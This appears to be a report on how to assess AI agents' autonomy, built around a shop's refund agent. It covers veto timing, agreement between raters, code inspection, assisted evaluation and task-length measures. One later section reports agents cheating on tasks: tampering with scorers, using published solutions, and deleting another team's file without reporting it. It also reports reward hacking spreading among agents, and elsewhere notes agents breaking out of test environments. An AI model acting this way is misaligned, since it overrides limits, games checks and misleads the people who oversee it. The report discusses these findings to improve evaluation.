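A veto lowers the autonomy level only if someone has time to use it. During a shift, the clerk in setup C has plenty of time, because 10,000 requests a month come to about 14 an hour, which take seven minutes to check. If the shop grew to 100,000 requests a month, checking them all would take about 68 minutes of every hour. Some refunds would then go out unchecked even with the clerk at the desk, so the assessor should raise the level for refunds to high, even though the software hasn't changed.

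Sometimes one approval covers many actions. If the clerk in setup B receives a list of 50 refunds, reads each one and approves them together, the agent's autonomy is still low. Reading the list should take about 25 minutes, so if the log records an approval after ten seconds, the clerk probably did not read it. If the clerk instead once clicked "always allow refunds under $50", the agent has high autonomy for all later refunds below that amount, because nobody approves them individually. The assessor should record this permission as a condition ("under $50, until the clerk withdraws permission"), not as an approval of each payment.

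Feng and colleagues give an example in which an approval makes little difference to risk. Suppose that one agent can earn revenue by itself, and another can do so only after its user gives a simple approval. A safety assessment that tested both agents without a user would rate the second as safer, even though the only practical difference is one click. Any other approval that people give routinely also makes little difference to risk.

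Another AI system may also supervise the agent. Suppose the shop replaced the clerk in setup B with a second agent that approves or refuses each refund. Feng and colleagues allow a user to be an AI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that an agent's direction could come from another AI system, so the level on their scales might not change. On the OECD's scale, the level would rise from low to high because no person would be involved. The second agent may well catch mistakes, so the assessor should still list it as a safeguard.

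When several agents work together, the assessor should also rate the combined system. Zheng and colleagues found that each part of their data-repair system had capability C3, while the combined system reached C4 because a supervising agent could link the steps of finding, diagnosing and fixing a gap. Combining agents can also raise autonomy. If one agent may write to a shared list of approved refunds and another pays everything on the list, together they can send money without anyone's agreement, even if neither could alone.

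In setup D, the agent may choose when to refer a request to the clerk. How much this protects customers and the shop depends on what triggers a referral. If the payment software refers every refund above $200, the assessor can test that rule. If the software also pays those refunds only after the clerk agrees, the assessor can record low autonomy for them. If the model refers only the requests it flags as doubtful, it could in principle settle any request alone, so its autonomy level is high for all requests.

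The share of requests that the agent refers is a poor measure of how well it chooses which ones to refer. It refers 1,000 requests a month, and would get 100 wrong if it handled all 10,000 itself. If its choices were no better than chance, the clerk would see only about ten of those mistakes, and the other 90 could cost the shop $3,600. If the agent recognised its own weak spots perfectly, the clerk would see all 100. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. They also warn that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

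### The case against a single ladder

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that automation can apply to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a single number for the whole system doesn't show where the person still contributes.

In Setup A, for example, the agent has no action autonomy on the OECD's scale, yet it finds the order, interprets the complaint and proposes the decision. If it misses an earlier refund for the same parcel, its draft will still seem reasonable to the clerk, who may pay twice. The clerk controls the payment but depends on the agent for nearly all the information that might justify refusing it.

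CSET's levels come closer to this model because they name stages of the task, but each level includes the ones before it, so a system that acts alone must also perceive and decide alone. Sheridan and Verplank's robot arm does not fit this scheme, because it removes the nut by itself but the operator chooses which nut to remove.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board went further in 2012 and advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a system performs many functions at once, only some of which may need a person, and that which ones do can change during a mission. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, makes a related complaint about a ladder popular among software engineers. A position on it shows how far an engineer trusts one agent, but not how skilled the engineer is at running many at once.

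There is still a strong practical case for a short scale. Boards, regulators and insurers have to compare systems they did not build, and an article from the Cloud Security Alliance argues that they cannot discuss the risks without a common vocabulary. It estimates that most organisations using agents have no formal classification of autonomy, though this is an impression from surveys and conversations with practitioners. Zheng and colleagues add that lawyers and risk managers take part in these reviews alongside engineers, and that people will ignore a scheme they find too complicated. The success of the SAE levels suggests that a short scale can be useful even when it leaves a lot out.

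The objection is convincing against a single number for a whole system, but much less convincing against a short scale that the assessor applies to each type of action. Levels for each action show that the agent in setup C sends messages freely while some of its refunds can be vetoed. They do not show who gathered the information or proposed the decision, so the assessor should note that separately for any action with serious consequences. For refunds in setup A, the note would be "no action autonomy; the agent selects the evidence and proposes the decision". Rating all four functions for each of the refund agent's four actions would take sixteen entries, which is reasonable for an engineer redesigning the refund desk but too many for a regulator comparing hundreds of systems.

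## How far assessors agree with one another

Two people can apply the same scale to the same AI system and assign different autonomy levels. Whether a rule for highly autonomous systems covers a particular system can therefore depend partly on who assessed it. Surveys from 2020 and 2021 measured how often people disagree, and autonomy was one of the hardest features to rate consistently.

### CSET's experiment

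In the CSET report that defined perception, decision and action autonomy, Aiken also tested how well people could apply those levels. She recruited 361 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Over two rounds, they made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions of AI systems. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and Caster, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs.

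Each person used one of four frameworks:

| Framework | Autonomy levels | What else people rated |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D (an early version of the OECD's) | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven other features |

Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. Framework C did best of the three short frameworks, but people using it rated autonomy consistently for only two of eight systems, compared with five of eight for impact. On average, its users matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. Random guessing among three levels would match them about 33% of the time. People mostly agreed about autonomy when it was obviously high, as with the missile defence system, which fires interceptors by itself.

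Among people who used Framework D to rate Caster, 76% gave it medium autonomy, while the experts rated it low. Even the experts' rating is debatable, because Caster only makes predictions for scientists to evaluate and so would have no action autonomy on the OECD's published scale. The people who chose "medium" may have taken it to mean "a fair amount", which is a natural reading of the word.

Aiken found that a rubric, a short table summarising the levels, improved ratings. This is fairly good evidence, because half the users of Framework A had the rubric and half did not. But even with the rubric, pairs of people agreed on autonomy only 28% of the time for two of the systems, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four levels.

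The evidence for descriptive labels is weaker. Aiken reports better results with "action", "decision" and "perception" than with "high", "medium" and "low", but Framework C, which used the descriptive labels, also had shorter definitions and one level fewer than Framework A. Framework B had the same two changes but kept vague labels, and it did almost as well on autonomy. Descriptive labels are still sensible, but they may account for only a small part of the improvement.

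Crowd workers may not represent assessors well. Only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on the whole survey. However, 11 US government officials who took the survey also struggled with autonomy, giving consistent ratings for 29% of the autonomy items and 57% of the impact items, though the group is too small to settle the matter. The experts whose ratings determined the "correct" answers also disagreed, and Aiken had to merge their ratings into a consensus. For that reason, Aiken considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

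### The OECD's consultation

The OECD put a longer version of its framework to the public in June 2021. It received more than 850 responses, but only 151 of them fully classified one of seven example systems. The OECD then calculated how consistently people answered each question:

| Feature | Average consistency | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether personal data are identifiable | 85% | 2 |
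| Technological maturity | 68% | 3 |
| Degree of human involvement | 58% | 3 |
| Level of autonomy | 56% | 3 |

Of the 24 scored features, only data quality scored lower than autonomy. The 85% overstates agreement because when there are two possible answers, the most common one always gets at least half the responses, while with three it can get as little as a third. Maturity is a fairer comparison because it had three possible answers, as autonomy did, and people agreed on it more often.

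The OECD concluded that people answer more consistently when a system has a specific application, but this was only partly true for autonomy. Answers about AlphaGo Zero were highly consistent, but those about the credit-scoring system were not, even though its application is just as specific. The OECD did not state in its summary of that system who grants the loan. If respondents knew no more than that, they lacked the fact on which the autonomy level depends.

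These results seem to contradict CSET's early notes for the OECD, which listed action autonomy among the easier features in January 2021. The notes drew on 114 classifications by 38 people, with more still coming in. A system counted as a success if a majority rated it correctly, and all but two did. The published report required 65% agreement. Under Framework D, only Caster reached that level for autonomy, and the answer most people chose differed from the experts'.

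The stricter threshold explains only part of the change. When Aiken lowered it to more than half, the share of systems with consistent autonomy ratings under Framework D rose from one in seven to three in seven, which is still poor. The responses that arrived after January probably explain some of the rest.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two assessors will sometimes agree by chance, especially if both often use the same level. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two assessors use the OECD's scale to rate ten AI systems at the online shop, including the refund agent in setup C. The table shows how many systems received each pair of ratings.

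| | Second assessor: none | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

They agree on seven systems, so raw agreement is 70%. The first assessor used "medium" for five systems and the second for two, so if they had assigned their ratings at random in these proportions, both would have chosen it 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. The same sum gives 1% for "none", 4% for "low" and 10% for "high", which makes 25% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

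kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", a convention that *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) follows. These labels mean little with ten systems, because kappa would rise to 0.72 if the second assessor changed one "high" to "medium".

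Some researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, the shop's assessors would score 0.85, because they never differ by more than one level. This overstates their agreement, because moving from medium to high removes any chance to stop a payment.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every system belongs at the same level. Suppose two assessors each rated nine of ten systems high and one medium, but chose different systems for "medium". They would agree on 80% of the systems, yet kappa would be −0.11. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern the "kappa paradox". In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether criticisms in human-written peer reviews were correct. The pairs agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, but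 kappa was only 0.12. An assessor should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and the table of ratings together.

### Recent studies

The systems in the CSET and OECD surveys are older than today's agents, whose autonomy can change with a user's settings. Recent studies cover agents, but most rate something slightly different from the autonomy of a deployment.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recorded 20 professionals as they analysed data with an AI agent. Two of the researchers independently rated how much each person had delegated, on a five-level scale. Although they had transcripts, screen recordings and every prompt, they chose the same level in only half the sessions. They never differed by more than one level, and weighted kappa was 0.65. When they coded how each person had handled phases of the work such as planning and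 review, they agreed on 91% of decisions, with an unweighted kappa of 0.84.

Assessors disagree similarly about how much autonomy an agent should have. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask its user, request something it lacked or refuse. Pairs of them agreed on 63% to 69% of scenarios, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.48. One of them gave the top confidence score to all but one rating, yet still disagreed with each of the others about a third of the time. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement was feasible in various work tasks. The experts' agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters.

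People agree much more on what a tool does. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three people labelled 120 agent tools by type of action and reached an alpha of 0.88. They saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, so they could all have missed the same hidden behaviour. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they support assessing one action at a time instead of forming a general impression of the system.

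### AI models as raters

An AI model can rate far more systems than a person can, and Anthropic used one to score tool calls for autonomy. A model's ratings match people's better on some questions than on others. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort about 177,000 agent tools by whether they gather information, analyse it or act on the environment. People who labelled samples without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. On whether tools gave access to a narrow or an open-ended environment, agreement was 72%, but kappa was only 0.3.

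*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on a five-level autonomy scale. The researchers asked software developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, then had three models from different companies rate the highest level of autonomy the developer accepted in each answer. The models followed a fixed series of tests, such as whether a person had to approve the AI's work before it took effect, and the majority rating was used. Two researchers also rated the answers of 67 participants. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.95 and 0.92 with the models and 0.94 with each other.

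The explicit tests probably explain much of the agreement, since the two researchers agreed with each other as closely as they did with the models. But Choudhuri and colleagues did not try the task without the tests, and they were rating people's stated preferences. A statement such as "I want to approve every change" is easier to classify than a deployment in which the clerk may or may not be at the desk. Models can also make the same mistake, which would make their agreement falsely reassuring.

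An assessor can use a model as an extra rater if the human rates first. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who review a model's labels tend to anchor on them. In that study, one researcher labelled the permissions each task needed without seeing the model's labels, but then judged the disagreements between the two sets of labels. The study recommends adding a second independent person.

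### How to reduce disagreement

An organisation can make its ratings more consistent with a short procedure:

1. Describe one specific use of the system, including who or what acts on its output and when that person is available.
2. Give two assessors the same description and a one-page rubric. Each level should describe what happens, such as "pays unless the clerk vetoes it in time", and include an example. In CSET's survey, the most common complaints were about unclear definitions and too few examples.
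3. Have the assessors rate each action separately, without seeing each other's answers, and write down the fact that decided each rating.
4. Compare the ratings, discuss every difference, and keep the original ratings along with the final one.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used a lighter version of the last step. Three people rated the difficulty of test questions on a scale from 0 to 5+, discussed only the questions where their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote. This saves time, but it is too lenient for a four-level autonomy scale, where a difference of one level matters. If two assessors cannot agree, a third can decide. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, a third person set the final grades after reading both raters' scores and reasons and examining the work.

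The assessors' written reasons often show what kind of disagreement they have. For refunds in setup C, one assessor might write "medium, because the clerk has an hour to veto" and the other "high, because nobody is at the desk for 73% of requests". They agree about the software, but only the second has checked the clerk's hours, so they can resolve the difference by giving refunds two lines in the record. If their disagreements about the other two systems have the same cause, they will then agree on all ten.

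Adding a second assessor roughly doubles the cost of the rating. An organization with many systems could have two people rate every action that moves money or cannot be undone, and only a sample of the other actions.

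## Testing how much human help the system needs

Two assessors can agree on an autonomy level and both be wrong if they relied on the same incomplete description. Before a system goes into use, an assessor can check the rating by inspecting the agent's code, testing the agent with different amounts of human help, and measuring how long a task its model can complete. The code is the most direct evidence of what the agent may do without a person, while the other two checks mainly show how well the agent would do it.

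### Inspecting the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent from the software around its language model, without running it. They worked with AutoGen, a free framework that developers use to build agents, and chose five criteria:

| Criterion | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
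| Environment | A container with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container without those limits | Direct access to the computer and the internet |
| Orchestration (how agents take turns) | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a person | Consults a person only about when to stop | Never consults a person |
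| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Code that runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer, cannot directly change the rest of the machine. Most of the scores depend on a few settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent always asks for human input, never asks, or asks only about stopping.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the highest autonomy score for actions, seven received it for environment and seven for human involvement. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, so whoever chooses a framework's defaults affects the autonomy of many agents at once. Composio was one exception, as it consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container.

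Agreement among the researchers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools to AutoGen or combine it with other frameworks, which makes it hard to see everything an agent can do. An assessor should therefore list an agent's tools before scoring its actions.

The five scores should stay separate because they do not all measure autonomy. The scores for actions and environment are closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, and an agent with good logs can still act alone. The human-in-the-loop score comes closest to an autonomy level.

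Even that score can be wrong. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input gets the lowest autonomy score, but if its developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers, much like the refund agent in setup C. Two other applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person and others that ran without anyone, yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest.

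In setup C, an assessor who read the code would find the one-hour timer but not the clerk's working hours. In setup D, the assessor would learn whether a fixed rule or the model's own judgement decides which requests go to the clerk, but not how good that judgement is. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in use, including how an agent adjusts to its users.

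Code inspection is still a good place to start. It takes few resources, it can take place before the agent is finished, and it cannot cause the kind of harm that Hiscott and colleagues reported from agents that broke out of test environments. But it requires the code, which a developer may refuse to show to a buyer.

### Finding the least help that works

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user, either a person or another AI agent, records the help given. The assessor chooses a success rate in advance and looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to reach it.

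Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to handle disputes with the courier over lost parcels, which are harder than refunds. The shop tests the agent on 100 old disputes and requires 90 successes.

1. The agent works alone. With 90 successes it would be at level 5, but it achieves only 71.
2. The clerk approves or rejects the agent's proposals and supplies passwords, as an approver would at level 4. The agent achieves 84 successes.
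3. The clerk also answers questions and states preferences, such as when to send a replacement before the courier has paid. This is the consultant's role at level 3. The agent achieves 93 successes, which is enough.
4. The assessor checks the clerk's record to confirm what kind of help the agent received, and rates it at level 3.

If the agent had also failed the third round, the clerk would have become a collaborator and then, if it failed again, an operator. Five rounds are expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the assessor expects. The next round includes less help if the agent succeeds and more help if it fails. In this example, starting at level 3 would have taken two rounds instead of three.

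The result depends heavily on the threshold. The same agent would be at level 4 if the shop had required 80 successes, and at level 5 if it had required 70. Chance also matters with only 100 tasks. An agent that succeeds in 93 could have a true success rate from about 86% to 97%, so a different 100 disputes might give a different level. The assessor should therefore report the success rate from every round along with the level.

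### Needing help and asking for it

Assisted evaluation has a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision and argue that capability benchmarks alone cannot measure it, but their procedure assigns a level according to how well the agent performs. If a better model raised the agent's unaided score from 71 to 91, the agent's level would rise from 3 to 5, even if the developer had not changed when the agent has to consult someone.

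In its ordinary work, the refund agent decides 99% of requests correctly. If the assessor counts a correct decision as a success, the agent passes the first round in all four setups and reaches level 5, even in setup A, where it cannot pay anyone.

Feng and colleagues could reply that the assessor should test the whole deployment and count a refund task as done only when the customer has the money. In setup B, the agent would then fail every refund task when working alone, because nobody approves the payments. It would pass once the clerk began approving them, which would put it at level 4. This is a better test, and assessors who use the method should run it this way. However, the level still wouldn't show whether the agent needs a person because it lacks permission to act alone or because it lacks the ability.

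Confusing an agent's ability with its permission is most dangerous when it has permission to act alone but lacks the ability. The agent that needed consultation on courier disputes might not consult anyone in use. If the shop connected it to the courier's claims system without requiring approval, it might settle all 100 disputes by itself and get 29 wrong. An assessor who thought "level 3" meant that the agent would consult the clerk would expect the clerk to prevent many of those mistakes.

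The assessor can reduce this risk by recording whether the agent stopped and asked for help or sent a wrong claim in each of the 29 disputes it failed alone. Stopping takes some of the clerk's time, whereas a wrong claim may cost the shop money. This record also shows whether the agent recognises when it needs help.

This matters because Feng and colleagues intend the test to support "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications and one environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool, for example.

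An assisted evaluation alone cannot establish the upper limit that a certificate of this kind sets, because an agent that needs help can still act without it. The certifying body would also have to inspect the approval rules and try to get the agent past them. Feng and colleagues only sketch assisted evaluation and report no trials of it. For now, it is more useful for estimating how much help a shop should plan to provide than for assigning an autonomy level.

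### METR's time horizon

A third kind of evidence concerns the model alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model runs.

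To estimate the horizon, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate tends to fall as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

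*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The horizon roughly triples in a year at the older rate and grows tenfold at the newer one, so a year-old measurement of what the best models can do will be far out of date.

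The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra notes that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. The November update added longer tasks.

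*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times more closely. METR averages the times of people who succeed at a task and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

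The same proportional increase in the time a task takes a person does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as those that take 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

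### Why a long horizon is not high autonomy

A time horizon indicates the most autonomy a system could use well. If a model fails most tasks that take a person a month, there is little point in letting it run a month-long project alone. But the horizon does not measure how much autonomy the system has been given. The refund agent has the same time horizon in all four setups, although its autonomy over payments ranges from none to high. A model with a short time horizon could also have unrestricted access to the shop's bank account.

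Some researchers have nevertheless treated task length as a scale of autonomy. A comparison of scales by Cihon and colleagues includes one based on METR's earlier work, which places tasks of a few minutes near the bottom, day-long tasks at level 4, and tasks that take a week or a month at level 5. On this scale, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be around level 4 even if a person had to approve everything it did. The scale is useful for capability thresholds in safety frameworks, but an assessor should not use its levels to record who has to approve an action such as a refund.

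The horizon is also a poor guide to whether an agent can safely work alone, because a 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. If the curve above held with b equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. A different value of b would change that figure greatly. Task length is also not the main cause of the refund agent's mistakes, since it gets 1% of refunds wrong even though the clerk can check each one in 30 seconds.

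Results on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two tests of judgement from the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A shop that wanted an agent to decide when to make exceptions for loyal customers would have to test that separately.

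An assessor may not find a time horizon for the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR measures public frontier models but sometimes skips releases or takes a while to add them. Any figure the assessor does find applies to the model running in METR's harness, not the shop's.

### Equal autonomy, different behaviour

An assessor can know exactly what an agent is allowed to do and how capable it is without knowing whether it will do the work honestly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

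*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the kinds of cheating. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, cross a boundary it should respect, or reach its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

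The scores differ enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences in autonomy are unlikely to explain much of this range. If the shop replaced one of these models with another in setup D, the autonomy level would stay the same, but the risk could change considerably. For example, if the shop judged its agent by how quickly it closed complaints, a model inclined to cheat might pay doubtful claims to get rid of them, or close complaints without resolving them.

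The scores are not precise enough to rank models that are close together. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The shop also cannot multiply a score by its 10,000 monthly requests, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of refund requests. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even with these limits, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% does not look like an accident.

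Cheating can also distort the tests in the earlier parts of an assessment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of these passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Instructions not to cheat helped, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the prompts made four models cheat more.

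In the courier test, if the agent cheated in four of its 93 successes, the honest total would be 89, below the threshold. The agent would then need more help and would receive a lower autonomy level. An assessor who checks only whether the agent passed could therefore give a dishonest agent a higher autonomy level than an honest one. Somebody has to read what the agent did in at least a sample of the successes.

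An agent may also behave differently in a team than it does alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents were also given a new problem with no teammates' work to see. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. If the shop plans to run several agents that can read one another's work, it should test them together.

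### What benchmarks leave out for public bodies

A good benchmark result may be even less informative for a government office than for a shop. Besides reaching the right answer, public bodies have to follow fair procedures, document their decisions and treat people impartially. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses research on public administration to set out what a benchmark should include. The tasks should be realistic, relevant to the public sector and linked into whole processes, and the benchmark should report cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

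Rystrøm and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents, using a language model whose work experts had validated. No benchmark met all the criteria, and the largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in the range of measures. This is partly because the criteria are demanding. The researchers deliberately ignored how difficult it would be to build a benchmark that met them, and a benchmark for programmers doesn't need to include benefit claims. The finding is a good reason not to rely on a general benchmark when buying an agent for a public office, but it does not show that the agents would do badly there.

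The emphasis on whole processes comes partly from past failures. Researchers who study the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, often argue that too much attention goes to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. An agent might judge a complete file correctly and still do harm if it had requested the wrong documents or failed to explain how to appeal.

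A benchmark's overall accuracy doesn't show whether mistakes fall unfairly on one group. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to decide 10,000 claims a month and, like the refund agent, it gets 1% of them wrong. If half of those 100 mistakes affect the 500 claimants who write in a second language, the error rate is 10% for them and about 0.5% for everybody else. The office could detect this gap by testing the agent on its own closed cases, from the first letter to the appeal, and calculating the error rate separately for each group.

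## Rating technological maturity

Technological maturity is how far a system has progressed from an idea to a product in everyday use. It is separate from autonomy, because a shop could let an agent pay refunds by itself on the first day of a trial or only after years of service. The usual measure of maturity is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale.

### The nine levels

NASA developed the scale for space technology, and Mankins described its nine levels in 1995. *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) adapted it to AI for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The OECD based the levels in its 2022 framework on that work. The table shortens the OECD's descriptions and adds possible evidence for the refund agent.

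| TRL | What exists | The OECD's sample evidence | Evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A scientific article | A paper on models that follow written rules |
| 2 | An idea for an application | A publication about the application | A plan to use such a model for refunds |
| 3 | Proof of concept for separate parts | Laboratory measurements | The model's score at matching complaints to refund rules |
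| 4 | Parts that work together in a controlled setting | An ad hoc assembly in the laboratory | The model looks up invented orders |
| 5 | Parts that work together in a realistic setting | A realistic laboratory assembly | The model and its lookup tool handle old requests |
| 6 | A prototype in a realistic setting | Tests in a simulated workplace | The whole agent handles old requests with a dummy payment interface |
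| 7 | A prototype in real operation | Tests in a clinic or a vehicle | The agent handles real requests in a trial |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | An evaluation against the requirements | The final version stays within the shop's error limit |
| 9 | A finished system in everyday use | Use under operational conditions | The agent runs the refund desk |

The OECD notes that TRLs are a rough measure. They describe how complete a system is and where people have tested it, but they set no minimum number of cases and no maximum error rate. A prototype that has paid one real refund and a prototype that has paid 1,000 could both be at TRL 7.

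### Maturity and breadth of deployment

The OECD rates breadth of deployment separately, by how many people a system affects. The lowest level is a pilot project. Narrow deployment covers, for example, one company or one small region, and broad deployment might cover one sector in several countries. Widespread deployment spans countries and sectors.

| System | Maturity | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
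| Credit scoring | TRL 9 | Broad | Low |
| Factory management | TRL 9 | Narrow | Medium |
| AlphaGo Zero | TRL 8 | Narrow | High |

AlphaGo Zero is the most autonomous of these systems and the least mature. It plays Go better than any professional, but the OECD describes it as not yet in production, with DeepMind's engineers as its users. The factory system is as mature as the credit-scoring system, although it affects far fewer people. The refund agent could likewise reach TRL 9 while deployed at a single shop.

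### Why agents are hard to place on the scale

People who classified systems for the OECD's consultation agreed more often about maturity than about autonomy, but none of their examples was an agent built on a general-purpose language model. Such a model can be mature for one task and untested for another. The OECD rated GPT-3 at TRL 7 only as a creative-writing application, and noted that one giving medical advice would need different treatment.

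Martinez-Plumed and colleagues plotted readiness against generality and found that only technologies with narrow abilities could reach high TRLs. General models have become everyday products since those charts were made in 2020, but it is still hard to give such a model a single rating. The refund agent might be at TRL 9 for broken parcels but TRL 6 for courier disputes, which it has handled only in tests. An assessor should therefore rate each task in a deployment rather than the model.

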